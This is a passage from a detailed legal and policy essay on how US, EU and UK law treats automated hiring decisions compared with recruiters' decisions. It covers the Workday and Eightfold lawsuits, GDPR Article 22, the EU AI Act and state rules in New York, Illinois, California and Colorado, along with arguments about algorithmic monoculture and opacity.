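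In March 2026, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* held that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts in other circuits have held that they can't. Bussing thinks the ruling followed decades of ordinary practice (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). In July, the judge refused to let Workday appeal the issue before the rest of the case is over.

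The plaintiffs had also added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although not all of them live in the state. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let these claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs its tools and runs its screening from its California headquarters. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on that of its customers. Under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own part in hiring. A vendor based in California could therefore face claims under that state's law from applicants across the country, whereas California law would not normally apply when a manager in Ohio rejects an Ohio applicant. Judge Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim about proxies for illness.

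None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. The company says its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers control their own hiring.

### Who holds the evidence?

The Workday case also shows that an applicant may have to find out whether software rejected her before she can prove discrimination. Mobley inferred from the timing of his rejections that software was probably responsible, but an employer could also schedule the email about a human decision for the night. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research showing that some applicants don't know that automated screening exists.

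Even the people who wanted to join Mobley's case faced this problem. Their lawyers proposed letting them pick the employers they had applied to from a list of Workday's customers. Workday objected that publishing the list could harm its competitive position, HR Dive reported in August 2025. In a *Notice of Tentative Ruling*, Judge Lin proposed that people type in the employers' names instead, which would have required someone who had sent out hundreds of applications over five years to remember where they went. An administrator would then check their eligibility against a list of employers that had switched on the AI features.

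*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a magistrate judge's May 2026 ruling on what evidence Workday had to produce. The judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data from Workday's bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs also wanted the applicant data of Workday's customers. The judge held that Workday did not control these data, even though its contracts allow it to release them under a court order. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

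The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports on the make-up of its own workforce, including those on employees' race and sex that it filed with the EEOC. These reports are relevant because Workday uses the same tools itself.

This ruling seriously weakens the argument that software is more transparent than a manager, because somebody has already run the bias tests and the plaintiffs can't see the data. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. Privilege doesn't stop the plaintiffs' own expert from testing the software, but the expert needs access to it and to a large number of applications.

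A vendor may also refuse access because its model is a trade secret. This probably matters more before a lawsuit than during one, since a US judge can order the vendor to show the model to the other side's experts and forbid them to share it. The problem is worse if the model no longer exists. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors update parsers and retrain models continuously, while employers change their thresholds. If the retailer retrains its model every month, an expert who gets access two years later can learn how the current model scores the applicant, but not why the old one rejected her. US federal rules require private employers to keep application records for a year, or longer once someone files a charge. The rules were written long before employers used machine learning in hiring, and they do not mention versions of a model.

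An American applicant also has to allege enough facts to make discrimination plausible before a judge will order the other side to hand over evidence. Mobley could point to more than 100 rejections by companies that all used the same vendor, but a woman whom the retailer rejects once has no such pattern.

### Silence and the burden of proof in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on opaque pay decisions in *Danfoss* (1989), long before employers bought scoring software. A Danish manufacturer paid workers in the same grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average, and employees couldn't tell how the company had calculated anyone's supplement. The Court held that when a pay system lacks all transparency, and women show that they earn less than men on average across a fairly large number of employees,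 the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

EU directives now apply a similar rule to hiring. Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The UK's Equality Act does much the same. If the retailer used an opaque model that passed 60% of men and 42% of women, it could not defend itself by saying that nobody knows how the model works.

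Unlike the workers in *Danfoss*, who had pay figures, a rejected applicant usually knows only about herself. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview, although her qualifications matched its advertisement, and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to this information. It added that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts supporting a presumption of discrimination, alongside her qualifications and the lack of an interview.

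An employer's silence about why it rejected an applicant may not be enough by itself to prove discrimination. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs within the company, which did not call the managers who rejected him as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that the employment tribunal did not have to infer anything from their absence. The applicant must first prove facts that point to discrimination.

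These rules apply equally to software and managers, but they may be harder on an employer that uses an opaque model. A manager can explain in court why he preferred another candidate, and the judge may believe him. An employer that relied on a score it can't explain needs help from its vendor. Data-protection law may also give the applicant a right to an explanation of an automated decision, which could supply some of the facts she needs.

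### The attempt to open Eightfold's scores

In January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in a California state court. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants, including from outside their applications, and scores them from 0 to 5 on their likely success in a job. Their main claim is under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law about companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. They do not allege discrimination.

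If an Eightfold score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer must get the applicant's permission before obtaining it and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. Eightfold would also have to show her the information it holds and investigate any errors she reports. She has no equivalent way to examine a recruiter's private opinion of her résumé.

The result is likely to depend on where Eightfold gets its data. The company denies scraping social media and says it uses only information that candidates choose to share or its customers provide. If that is true, it can argue that it merely supplies software that employers use to evaluate their own applicants. When the plaintiffs filed the suit, a proposed class action, courts had barely considered whether the Act covers AI hiring scores. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024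 that the Act could cover them, but withdrew it the following year.

Even a complete victory would not give applicants everything they need to prove discrimination. A woman who sees her own score and the data behind it may discover that a parser recorded an employment gap that never existed, but she still wouldn't know how the software scored men.

### When is software more exposed than a manager?

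Software is most open to a discrimination claim when a large employer or vendor applies one stable version to many thousands of people and keeps the records. At that scale, even a tiny disparity can be statistically significant. If 50% of a million men and 49.5% of a million women pass, the z-score is about 7, although the women's pass rate is 99% of the men's. A judge would then have to decide whether so small a difference matters in practice, which would never come up for a manager who sees 40 people a year.

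Intentional discrimination is usually easier to prove against a manager than against software. A manager writes emails and interview notes, his colleagues can testify about his remarks, and the applicant may have met him. In Mobley's case, which involved software, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed. The exception is an employer that programs its software to discriminate, as iTutorGroup allegedly did. Code that rejects women at 55 is better evidence of intent than almost anything a manager is likely to write.

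When managers can decide how much weight to give a software score, the logs can record each time they overrule it. But the employer can argue that its managers caused the rejections, and that applicants therefore cannot combine their cases. An applicant may then have to prove both how the software scored people and how each manager used the scores.

A small employer that buys a screening tool and receives 40 applications faces hardly more legal risk than one that reads them by hand, unless the applicants can sue the vendor and use data from its other customers. Sample size matters much less if an applicant claims that a rule screened her out because of her disability. A log showing that the retailer's filter rejected her because of the 14 months may be stronger evidence than statistics about thousands of other people.

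## What extra duties apply only when software takes part in the decision?

An employer that lets software reject applicants may have to tell them so, explain the result, correct errors in the data, publish a bias audit or keep logs. It owes few of these duties if a recruiter makes the same decision by hand. Which ones apply depends on the jurisdiction and on how the software works. Some laws cover only decisions with no meaningful human involvement, some cover only software that learns from data, and others cover any computation that affects the outcome. The retailer's six-month rule, which a person wrote and a program applies, falls under some of these laws but not others.

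### The EU's ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that this right is a prohibition, so the applicant doesn't have to object first. The retailer breaks the law by running its filter unless one of three exceptions applies.

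Employers are most likely to rely on the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract with the applicant. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities described a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may be unable to find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant applications. A retailer with 200 applicants could hardly make that argument, since a recruiter could read 200 résumés in a few days. Even the popular employer would need its software to remove irrelevant applications, and a 14-month gap does not make her application irrelevant.

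An employer can also rely on the applicant's explicit consent, but only if she gives it freely. That is difficult if refusing means losing the chance of a job, so the employer would probably have to offer a recruiter's assessment to anyone who preferred one. The remaining exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises. The preamble's examples are detecting fraud and tax evasion, which have little to do with hiring shop staff.

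An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must set out the safeguards. The applicant with the 14-month gap could use these rights to explain that she was having cancer treatment. But she would usually do so after the rejection, and perhaps after the retailer had filled the job.

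The rule is tighter for "special categories" of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. An employer may base a solely automated decision on them only if the applicant explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and the employer needs suitable safeguards in either case. Needing the decision for a contract is not enough. Age and sex are not on the list, so this rule protects disabled applicants more than mothers or older workers.

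If the applicant mentions chemotherapy in a cover letter and a model scores the letter, the retailer is using health data. Whether the employment gap alone counts as health data is less clear. In *OT* (2022), a case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court held that data can be sensitive if they reveal something sensitive indirectly, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A fourteen-month gap reveals much less, because the applicant might have spent it travelling. A model that combined the gap with other clues to predict sick leave would probably be using health data.

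Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, but some of the GDPR's other duties still do. An employer that bases significant decisions on systematic and extensive automated evaluation must assess the risks before it starts, even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation has made a solely automated decision about them, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

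The Court of Justice largely settled the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might suffice.

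The retailer could do this in one sentence, telling the applicant that her employment gap was 14 months, that the filter's limit was six, and that she would have passed with a gap within that limit. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the retailer or its vendor would have to change some of her data and run the application again, much as an expert does in a lawsuit. This kind of explanation can be true but misleading, because the employer could mention only that another year of experience would have changed the result, when a shorter gap or a different postcode would have changed it too.

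Dun & Bradstreet also argued that it had trade secrets to protect. The Court held that a company making this argument must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. An American applicant would normally have to sue to get such a review.

The explanation covers only the applicant's own case, so it would help her more with a disability claim than with one that depends on other applicants' pass rates.

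### The UK's looser rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most data, employers may now make solely automated decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including their own "legitimate interests", as long as the applicant's interests do not outweigh them. They no longer have to show that automation is necessary for a contract or ask for the applicant's consent.

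The old approach still applies to health and other sensitive data. An employer using such data in a solely automated decision needs the applicant's explicit consent. Otherwise it must show a substantial public interest, and that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. So a British retailer could let a model mark down an applicant for an employment gap without consent, but it would need consent or the public-interest grounds to let the model mark someone down for mentioning chemotherapy in a cover letter.

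In return for this freedom, the employer must provide safeguards for every significant decision of this kind. It must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The duty to give information is arguably clearer than in the EU, where Article 22 itself does not mention it and the applicant may have to make an access request.

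If the ICO is right that a knockout question involves no "decision", an applicant rejected by one gets none of these safeguards. The retailer could make the same argument about its gap rule, but an applicant rejected by a model for the same gap is plainly protected. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they decide how much the employer must explain, but the judgment does not bind them because it came after Brexit.

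### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The EU may loosen its own rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the right at the start of Article 22 with a list of the conditions under which an organisation may make a solely automated decision. The three current conditions would stay the same. The Commission also wanted to make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

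EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this change would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It warns that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also criticises the move away from a general ban.

The new opening probably matters less than these critics fear, because both versions allow solely automated decisions in the same three situations and no others. The change to the meaning of "necessary" matters more for hiring. It would remove the best argument against the retailer with 200 applicants, which is that a recruiter could have read their résumés. The retailer would still have to show that it needed the decision in order to make a contract, but a court might accept that any employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject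 somebody.

The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council's later draft of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its preamble keeps the Commission's point that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could take. Where several automated methods would be equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one.

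The June draft would keep the ban but widen the exception that employers are most likely to use. The October text may differ in detail. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that negotiators amended the GDPR part again that month to require a report on whether the burden on small companies is proportionate. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes changes on sensitive data and AI training in the agreed position, but none on automated decisions.

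The Omnibus would also affect access requests, whether a person or software made the decision. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse a request if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might have used this to refuse a rejected applicant who wanted evidence for a discrimination claim. The Council's June draft would instead require the organisation to demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal to demand compensation. This is safer for the applicant, but the draft's preamble also counts requests intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive. An employer facing a lawsuit could try to rely on that.

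None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the Council agree. Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and is due to do so in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

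### The EU AI Act

If a recruiter reads every application carefully and treats the software's score as one piece of evidence, Article 22 doesn't apply, but the EU's AI Act still can, because it also covers systems that only assist a decision. The Act classes AI systems for recruitment or selection as high-risk, including those that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It makes an exception for tools that do narrow procedural tasks, which might cover a simple parser, but not for tools that profile people. Most scoring tools profile people, because they predict how well an applicant would perform.

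Most of the extra duties fall on vendors. They must manage risks, examine their training data for possible bias, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The employer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them.

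Under Article 86, a rejected applicant who asks the employer for an explanation is entitled to clear and meaningful information about "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect her significantly, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right, so a disabled applicant who suspects that the tool screened her out should qualify.

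The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader than the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because it applies even if a person made the final decision. But it may require less detail, since an employer could describe the tool's role without showing how different data would have changed the applicant's score. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so an applicant rejected by software alone would mainly rely on the GDPR.

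The duties for high-risk hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Council gave final approval on 29 June to an amendment postponing them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to help anyone before then. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. An employer that keeps an old tool could therefore have fewer duties than one that buys a new tool.

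The Act probably doesn't cover the retailer's gap rule. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and the retailer's program just subtracts one date from another and rejects anyone with a gap of more than six months. If the retailer replaced the rule with a model that weighed the gap against the applicant's experience, it would have to send notices, keep logs and give explanations, even though the model might well be fairer to her.

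### New York City's bias audits and Illinois's notice

New York City was the first American jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

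The auditor calculates the four-fifths rule's ratio for each sex, race and ethnicity, using how often applicants pass or how often they score above the median. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied, but it has also given rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

The audit required by Local Law 144 doesn't cover disability or age. There are some practical reasons to leave out disability. Employers generally can't ask applicants about it before making an offer, and disabilities are so varied that a single pass rate for all disabled people might hide a tool's effect on one group, such as blind people. Even so, a tool can have perfect audit ratios and reject everyone who has had a long illness. The notice to applicants must include instructions for requesting another selection process or an accommodation, but the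 law doesn't require the employer to provide another process.

The city's definition is also narrow, covering only tools that issue a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. The computer must also have helped choose the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover a fixed rule like the retailer's.

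Few employers appear to comply. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since some used no such tool and others may have decided that the definition didn't cover theirs. But outsiders can't tell these employers from those that ignore the law.

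Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Enforcement relies on complaints, but applicants who get no notice have no reason to suspect that a tool was used. The penalties are also small, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. By comparison, the GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

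Illinois House Bill 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to require employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It does not require an audit, but it covers disability. It also bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits. Anyone harmed by a violation can file a complaint with the state's Department of Human Rights and then go to court, whereas applicants in New York City mostly depend on the city to enforce its audit rule.

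The ban on discriminatory effects comes close to a separate test for liability. It refers only to AI and does not mention the defence that a practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If courts took it literally, an employer could justify a recruiter's rule of thumb but not a model that learned the same rule. Courts may well read the usual defence into the ban, since legislators would have needed to say more to abolish that defence for software alone. The ban also does not cover a hand-written gap rule, because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

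### California and Colorado

Two broader state regimes start on 1 January 2027, and both apply whether or not the software uses machine learning. California's is a set of regulations under its consumer privacy law, which also protects job applicants. Colorado's is Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026. It replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect and would have required employers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on what applicants can find out and do.

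Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California and Colorado define ADMT differently. In California, the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so the rules don't apply if a qualified person analyses the output and has the authority to change the result. The rules also cover only businesses with revenue above about $28 million a year and those that handle a lot of personal data. Colorado's law has no size threshold and applies whenever the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result.

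Suppose a recruiter carefully reads 50 applications ranked by software and uses the ranking to choose between candidates he finds equally good. The employer would probably have no duties under California's ADMT rules but would be covered in Colorado. The retailer's filter, which rejects people without human review, should be covered in both states if the retailer is big enough.

California requires a more detailed notice before the decision than Colorado does. The employer must tell applicants, by the time it collects their information, what kinds of information affect the software's output, how it will use that output and what part, if any, a person plays. The retailer would have to disclose that its software uses employment dates, which might lead the applicant to mention her treatment before the filter rejects her. A Colorado employer can meet its duty with a prominent public notice that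 it uses ADMT and directions for finding out more. Such a notice would not mention employment gaps.

After a decision, an applicant in California can ask what the system was for, how it processed her information, what output it produced and how the employer used it. The employer must also let applicants opt out of the software or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. In hiring, however, according to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer need not offer either if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A typing test easily fits this exception, but the retailer would have to argue that a 14-month gap measures how well someone can work in a shop.

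In Colorado, the employer must send every rejected applicant a plain-language description of the software's role within 30 days of the decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the act. Applicants in California have to ask for the equivalent information, and those who don't suspect that software was involved may never ask.

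The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, filed in August 2026, would require this disclosure to give the principal reasons for the rejection. A reference to "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If one fact led to automatic rejection, the employer would have to name it, so the retailer would have to tell the applicant that her employment gap had ruled her out. If the software scored her, the retailer would have to tell her the score. If the software inferred from her gap and her address that she would soon leave, the retailer would have to identify both the inference and the data behind it.

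Under the proposed rules, an employer also fails to comply if it cannot accurately explain the main reasons for the software's influence on the outcome. This goes further than most disclosure rules and would make it risky to reject people with a model that nobody at the employer or the vendor understands, even if the model is accurate and fair.

Two exceptions weaken these duties. An employer can withhold trade secrets if it tells the applicant it has done so. An employer that already sends notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law at issue in the Eightfold case, would not also have to give the reasons. In the draft's example, an employer uses software and a consumer report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The other 77 receive the federal notice with details about the software and their rights in Colorado, but perhaps not the reason for their rejection. The Colorado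 Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives a deadline of 26 October for most comments. The final rules, due by 1 January, could close this gap.

A rejected applicant in Colorado can see the personal data that the software used and correct factual errors, such as an employment gap that appears only because a parser misread a résumé. The applicant with a real 14-month gap has no such error to correct, and the right to correct does not cover scores, predictions or opinions. She can also ask for a person to review the decision, where that is commercially reasonable.

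Vendors in Colorado must give employers documentation on their software's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. Vendors and employers must both keep records of their compliance for at least three years. Those records may help an applicant who sues after the vendor has retrained its model, though the summary of the act does not mention keeping the old model.

Applicants cannot sue under the new Colorado act. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give the employer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. But an applicant who is told why the software rejected her could use that disclosure in a lawsuit under existing discrimination law, and the act sets out how to divide fault between vendor and employer in such a case. California's rules also depend on public enforcement, and the state has separate civil-rights regulations on automated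 hiring.

### What a recruiter would owe

Employers also have procedural duties when a recruiter works without software, especially in Europe. The employer must tell applicants how it uses their data, correct inaccurate data and normally answer an access request within a month. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland asked to see the exam he had failed, and the Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The same reasoning should cover a recruiter's interview notes. An applicant could normally obtain a typed note such as "14 months off, can she cope?", but not a thought the recruiter never recorded.

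The United States has no general equivalent, but some duties there apply to human and automated decisions alike. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report from an outside company must give the same notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act whether a manager or software made the decision. Larger businesses in California must let applicants see and correct their personal information even if no software took part in the decision.

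The biggest difference is the duty to give reasons. None of the laws in the table requires a recruiter who works without software to explain a rejection, but most of them give applicants some right to an explanation, or at least to information, if software rejected them. The last column covers only duties under the same law or the privacy law it is part of.

| Law | When it applies | Before the decision | After a rejection | Audits and records | Same decision by a recruiter alone |
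|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Any software, if no person is meaningfully involved | Notice of the automated decision and its logic | Explanation on request; human intervention; chance to contest | Risk assessment | Privacy notice; access to recorded data; correction |
| UK GDPR (since February 2026) | As in the EU, but perhaps not fixed rules | As in the EU | Information about the decision; human intervention; chance to contest | Risk assessment | As in the EU |
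| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | High-risk AI, even if it only assists | Notice | Explanation on request | Logs for six months or more | Nothing |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Learned models with a dominant role | Notice ten business days ahead | Details of the data on request | Yearly published audit by sex, race and ethnicity | Nothing |
| Illinois HB 3773 | AI used in employment decisions | Notice | No separate duty | No separate duty | Nothing |
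| California ADMT rules (from January 2027) | Any computation that replaces human judgment; mainly larger businesses | Detailed notice | Access to logic and output; opt-out or appeal, with an exception for hiring | Risk assessment | Privacy notice; access; correction |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Any computation that materially influences the decision | Short notice | Disclosure within 30 days; access; correction; human review | Records for three years | Nothing |

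## Should automated decisions be held to a higher standard than human ones?

Some hiring software should face stricter procedural duties than recruiters do, mainly software that many employers share, that nobody can explain, or that gives applicants no way to add information. There is little reason to also hold software to a stricter test for liability, because an unjustified rule harms an applicant equally whether a person or a program applies it. Experiments have found discrimination by both recruiters and software, and recruiters' bias against disabled applicants looks much larger, so the evidence doesn't show that recruiters are fairer.

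### One tool, many employers

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argued in 2022 that the danger of hiring software lies in its scale. They think a single employer wrongs nobody merely by using a silly criterion, such as the colour of applicants' shoelaces, unless it is also doing something like discriminating by race. But they object when a large part of the job market uses the same criterion. Their argument has three premises:

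- Any method of selection wrongly rejects some suitable people.
- If many employers share a method, it rejects the same people at all of them.
- Losing access to much of the job market is a serious harm, and needs a better justification than a single rejection does.

A shared hiring tool can make fewer mistakes than human recruiters and still leave more people without any interviews. Suppose that 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers. If each employer has its own recruiter, who wrongly rejects 20% of them independently of the others, the recruiters make 1,000 mistakes in total, but the chance that all five reject any given person is only about 1 in 3,000. If the employers instead share a tool that wrongly rejects 10%, it makes only 500 mistakes, but they all fall on the same 100 people, who get no interviews.

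Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 4 million applications, all made through the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking, and pymetrics reused their results for 330 days. On average, its models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which probably meant rejection. If outcomes had been independent across positions, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been recommended for none, as would about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%. This calculation ignores differences between positions, but the observed rates also exceed the paper's own baseline, which accounts for them.

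The data don't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because the researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. They compare their results with *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), a field experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicts. But the economists invented the applicants and made their résumés equally appealing, so there were no weak candidates for every employer to turn down. Among real applicants, human recruiters would also reject some people repeatedly.

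No applicant was rejected by every pymetrics model, either. When the researchers had 495 of the models assess 939 applicants, each applicant passed at least 52. An applicant would still need to apply for about 25 positions to be 99.9% sure of passing at least one assessment, compared with 10 if the models' results were independent.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared tool doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Imagine two employers with one job each and three applicants, Ann, Bea and Cal. If both employers use a tool that ranks them in that order, the first hires Ann, the second hires Bea, whom the first had turned down, and Cal gets no job. If the employers use different rankings, one of the three still gets no job.

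This is a good answer to the claim that shared software must leave more people unemployed, though it assumes that employers fill their vacancies. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the congestion that can result when several firms interview the same applicant. The objection also does little to explain who ends up without a job, and why. If every employer bought a filter with the retailer's six-month rule, the people left without jobs would disproportionately be those who had been ill or had raised children. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change over time. But the applicant's 14-month gap will stay on her résumé for years, whatever she does next.

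Employers may not correct the problem themselves. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model in 2021 in which two firms each hire one person, using either their own ranking or a more accurate shared one. As Hedden and Raghavan explain, each firm can be better off with the shared ranking whatever the other does, even though the firms would make better hires on average if both used their own, because two independent rankings contain more information than one. This result concerns the quality of hiring, not fairness to applicants, but it suggests that competition won't necessarily lead employers to use different tools.

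### Must software give better reasons than people do?

According to the argument from opacity, people should be able to challenge important decisions about them, which is hard if they don't know the reasons. A recruiter can say why he rejected someone, while a machine-learning model may rely on patterns that even its designers can't put into words. Employers that use such models should therefore have to do more to explain them.

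Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that a recruiter is any more transparent than an algorithm. Much human judgment happens below the level of conscious belief, and people invent reasons afterwards without realising it. A recruiter who says that an applicant "wasn't a good fit" may have been reacting to her accent. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues suggest that people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described in Young, 2022).

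Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they object to rules that require access to a model's inner workings, because we don't require judges to show what happens in their brains. They would accept the kind of reasons that people give each other, such as which factors counted most or what change would have led to a different result. The EU's Court of Justice suggested much the same in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

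Hiring law has a cruder double standard than the one they criticise. A recruiter who works without software usually doesn't owe a rejected applicant any reasons, so a consistent standard would either require recruiters to give them too or not require them for automated decisions.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a stricter standard for automated decisions than for human ones in 2022. Their main example is the 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, not just that the software "believed" the nose was too high. Similarly, if a parser reports an employment gap that doesn't exist, the employer may know that the software's reason was "the applicant had a gap" but can't fix the fault without finding out how the parser reads dates.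 Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people can inspect and redesign software far more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for what it does.

They also argue that some models' decisions are not based on the kind of reasons people ordinarily give. A model may combine hundreds of inputs into a quantity that matches no human concept, and a simple explanation of that quantity may be only an approximation that nobody can check. This argument supports a higher standard for opaque models, whereas the point about redesign applies to all software, including the retailer's one-line rule.

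Hill accepts in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that people are opaque, but says that their hidden processes are stable and familiar, while those of AI vary from system to system and may produce new forms of discrimination. That is a reason to test unfamiliar models before using them, but a less persuasive reason to leave recruiters unchecked, because familiar prejudice still keeps people out of jobs.

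A better reply to the double-standard objection may be that software should be compared with an organisation's whole hiring process rather than with one person. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that large organisations rarely let one person hire at their own discretion. They use rules, several decision-makers and chances to correct mistakes because individuals are unreliable and hard to understand. Software that replaces the whole process should come with similar protections. This argument is convincing where an employer had such a process, but weaker for a small firm whose owner used to just skim résumés.

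### Who is responsible for a bought-in tool?

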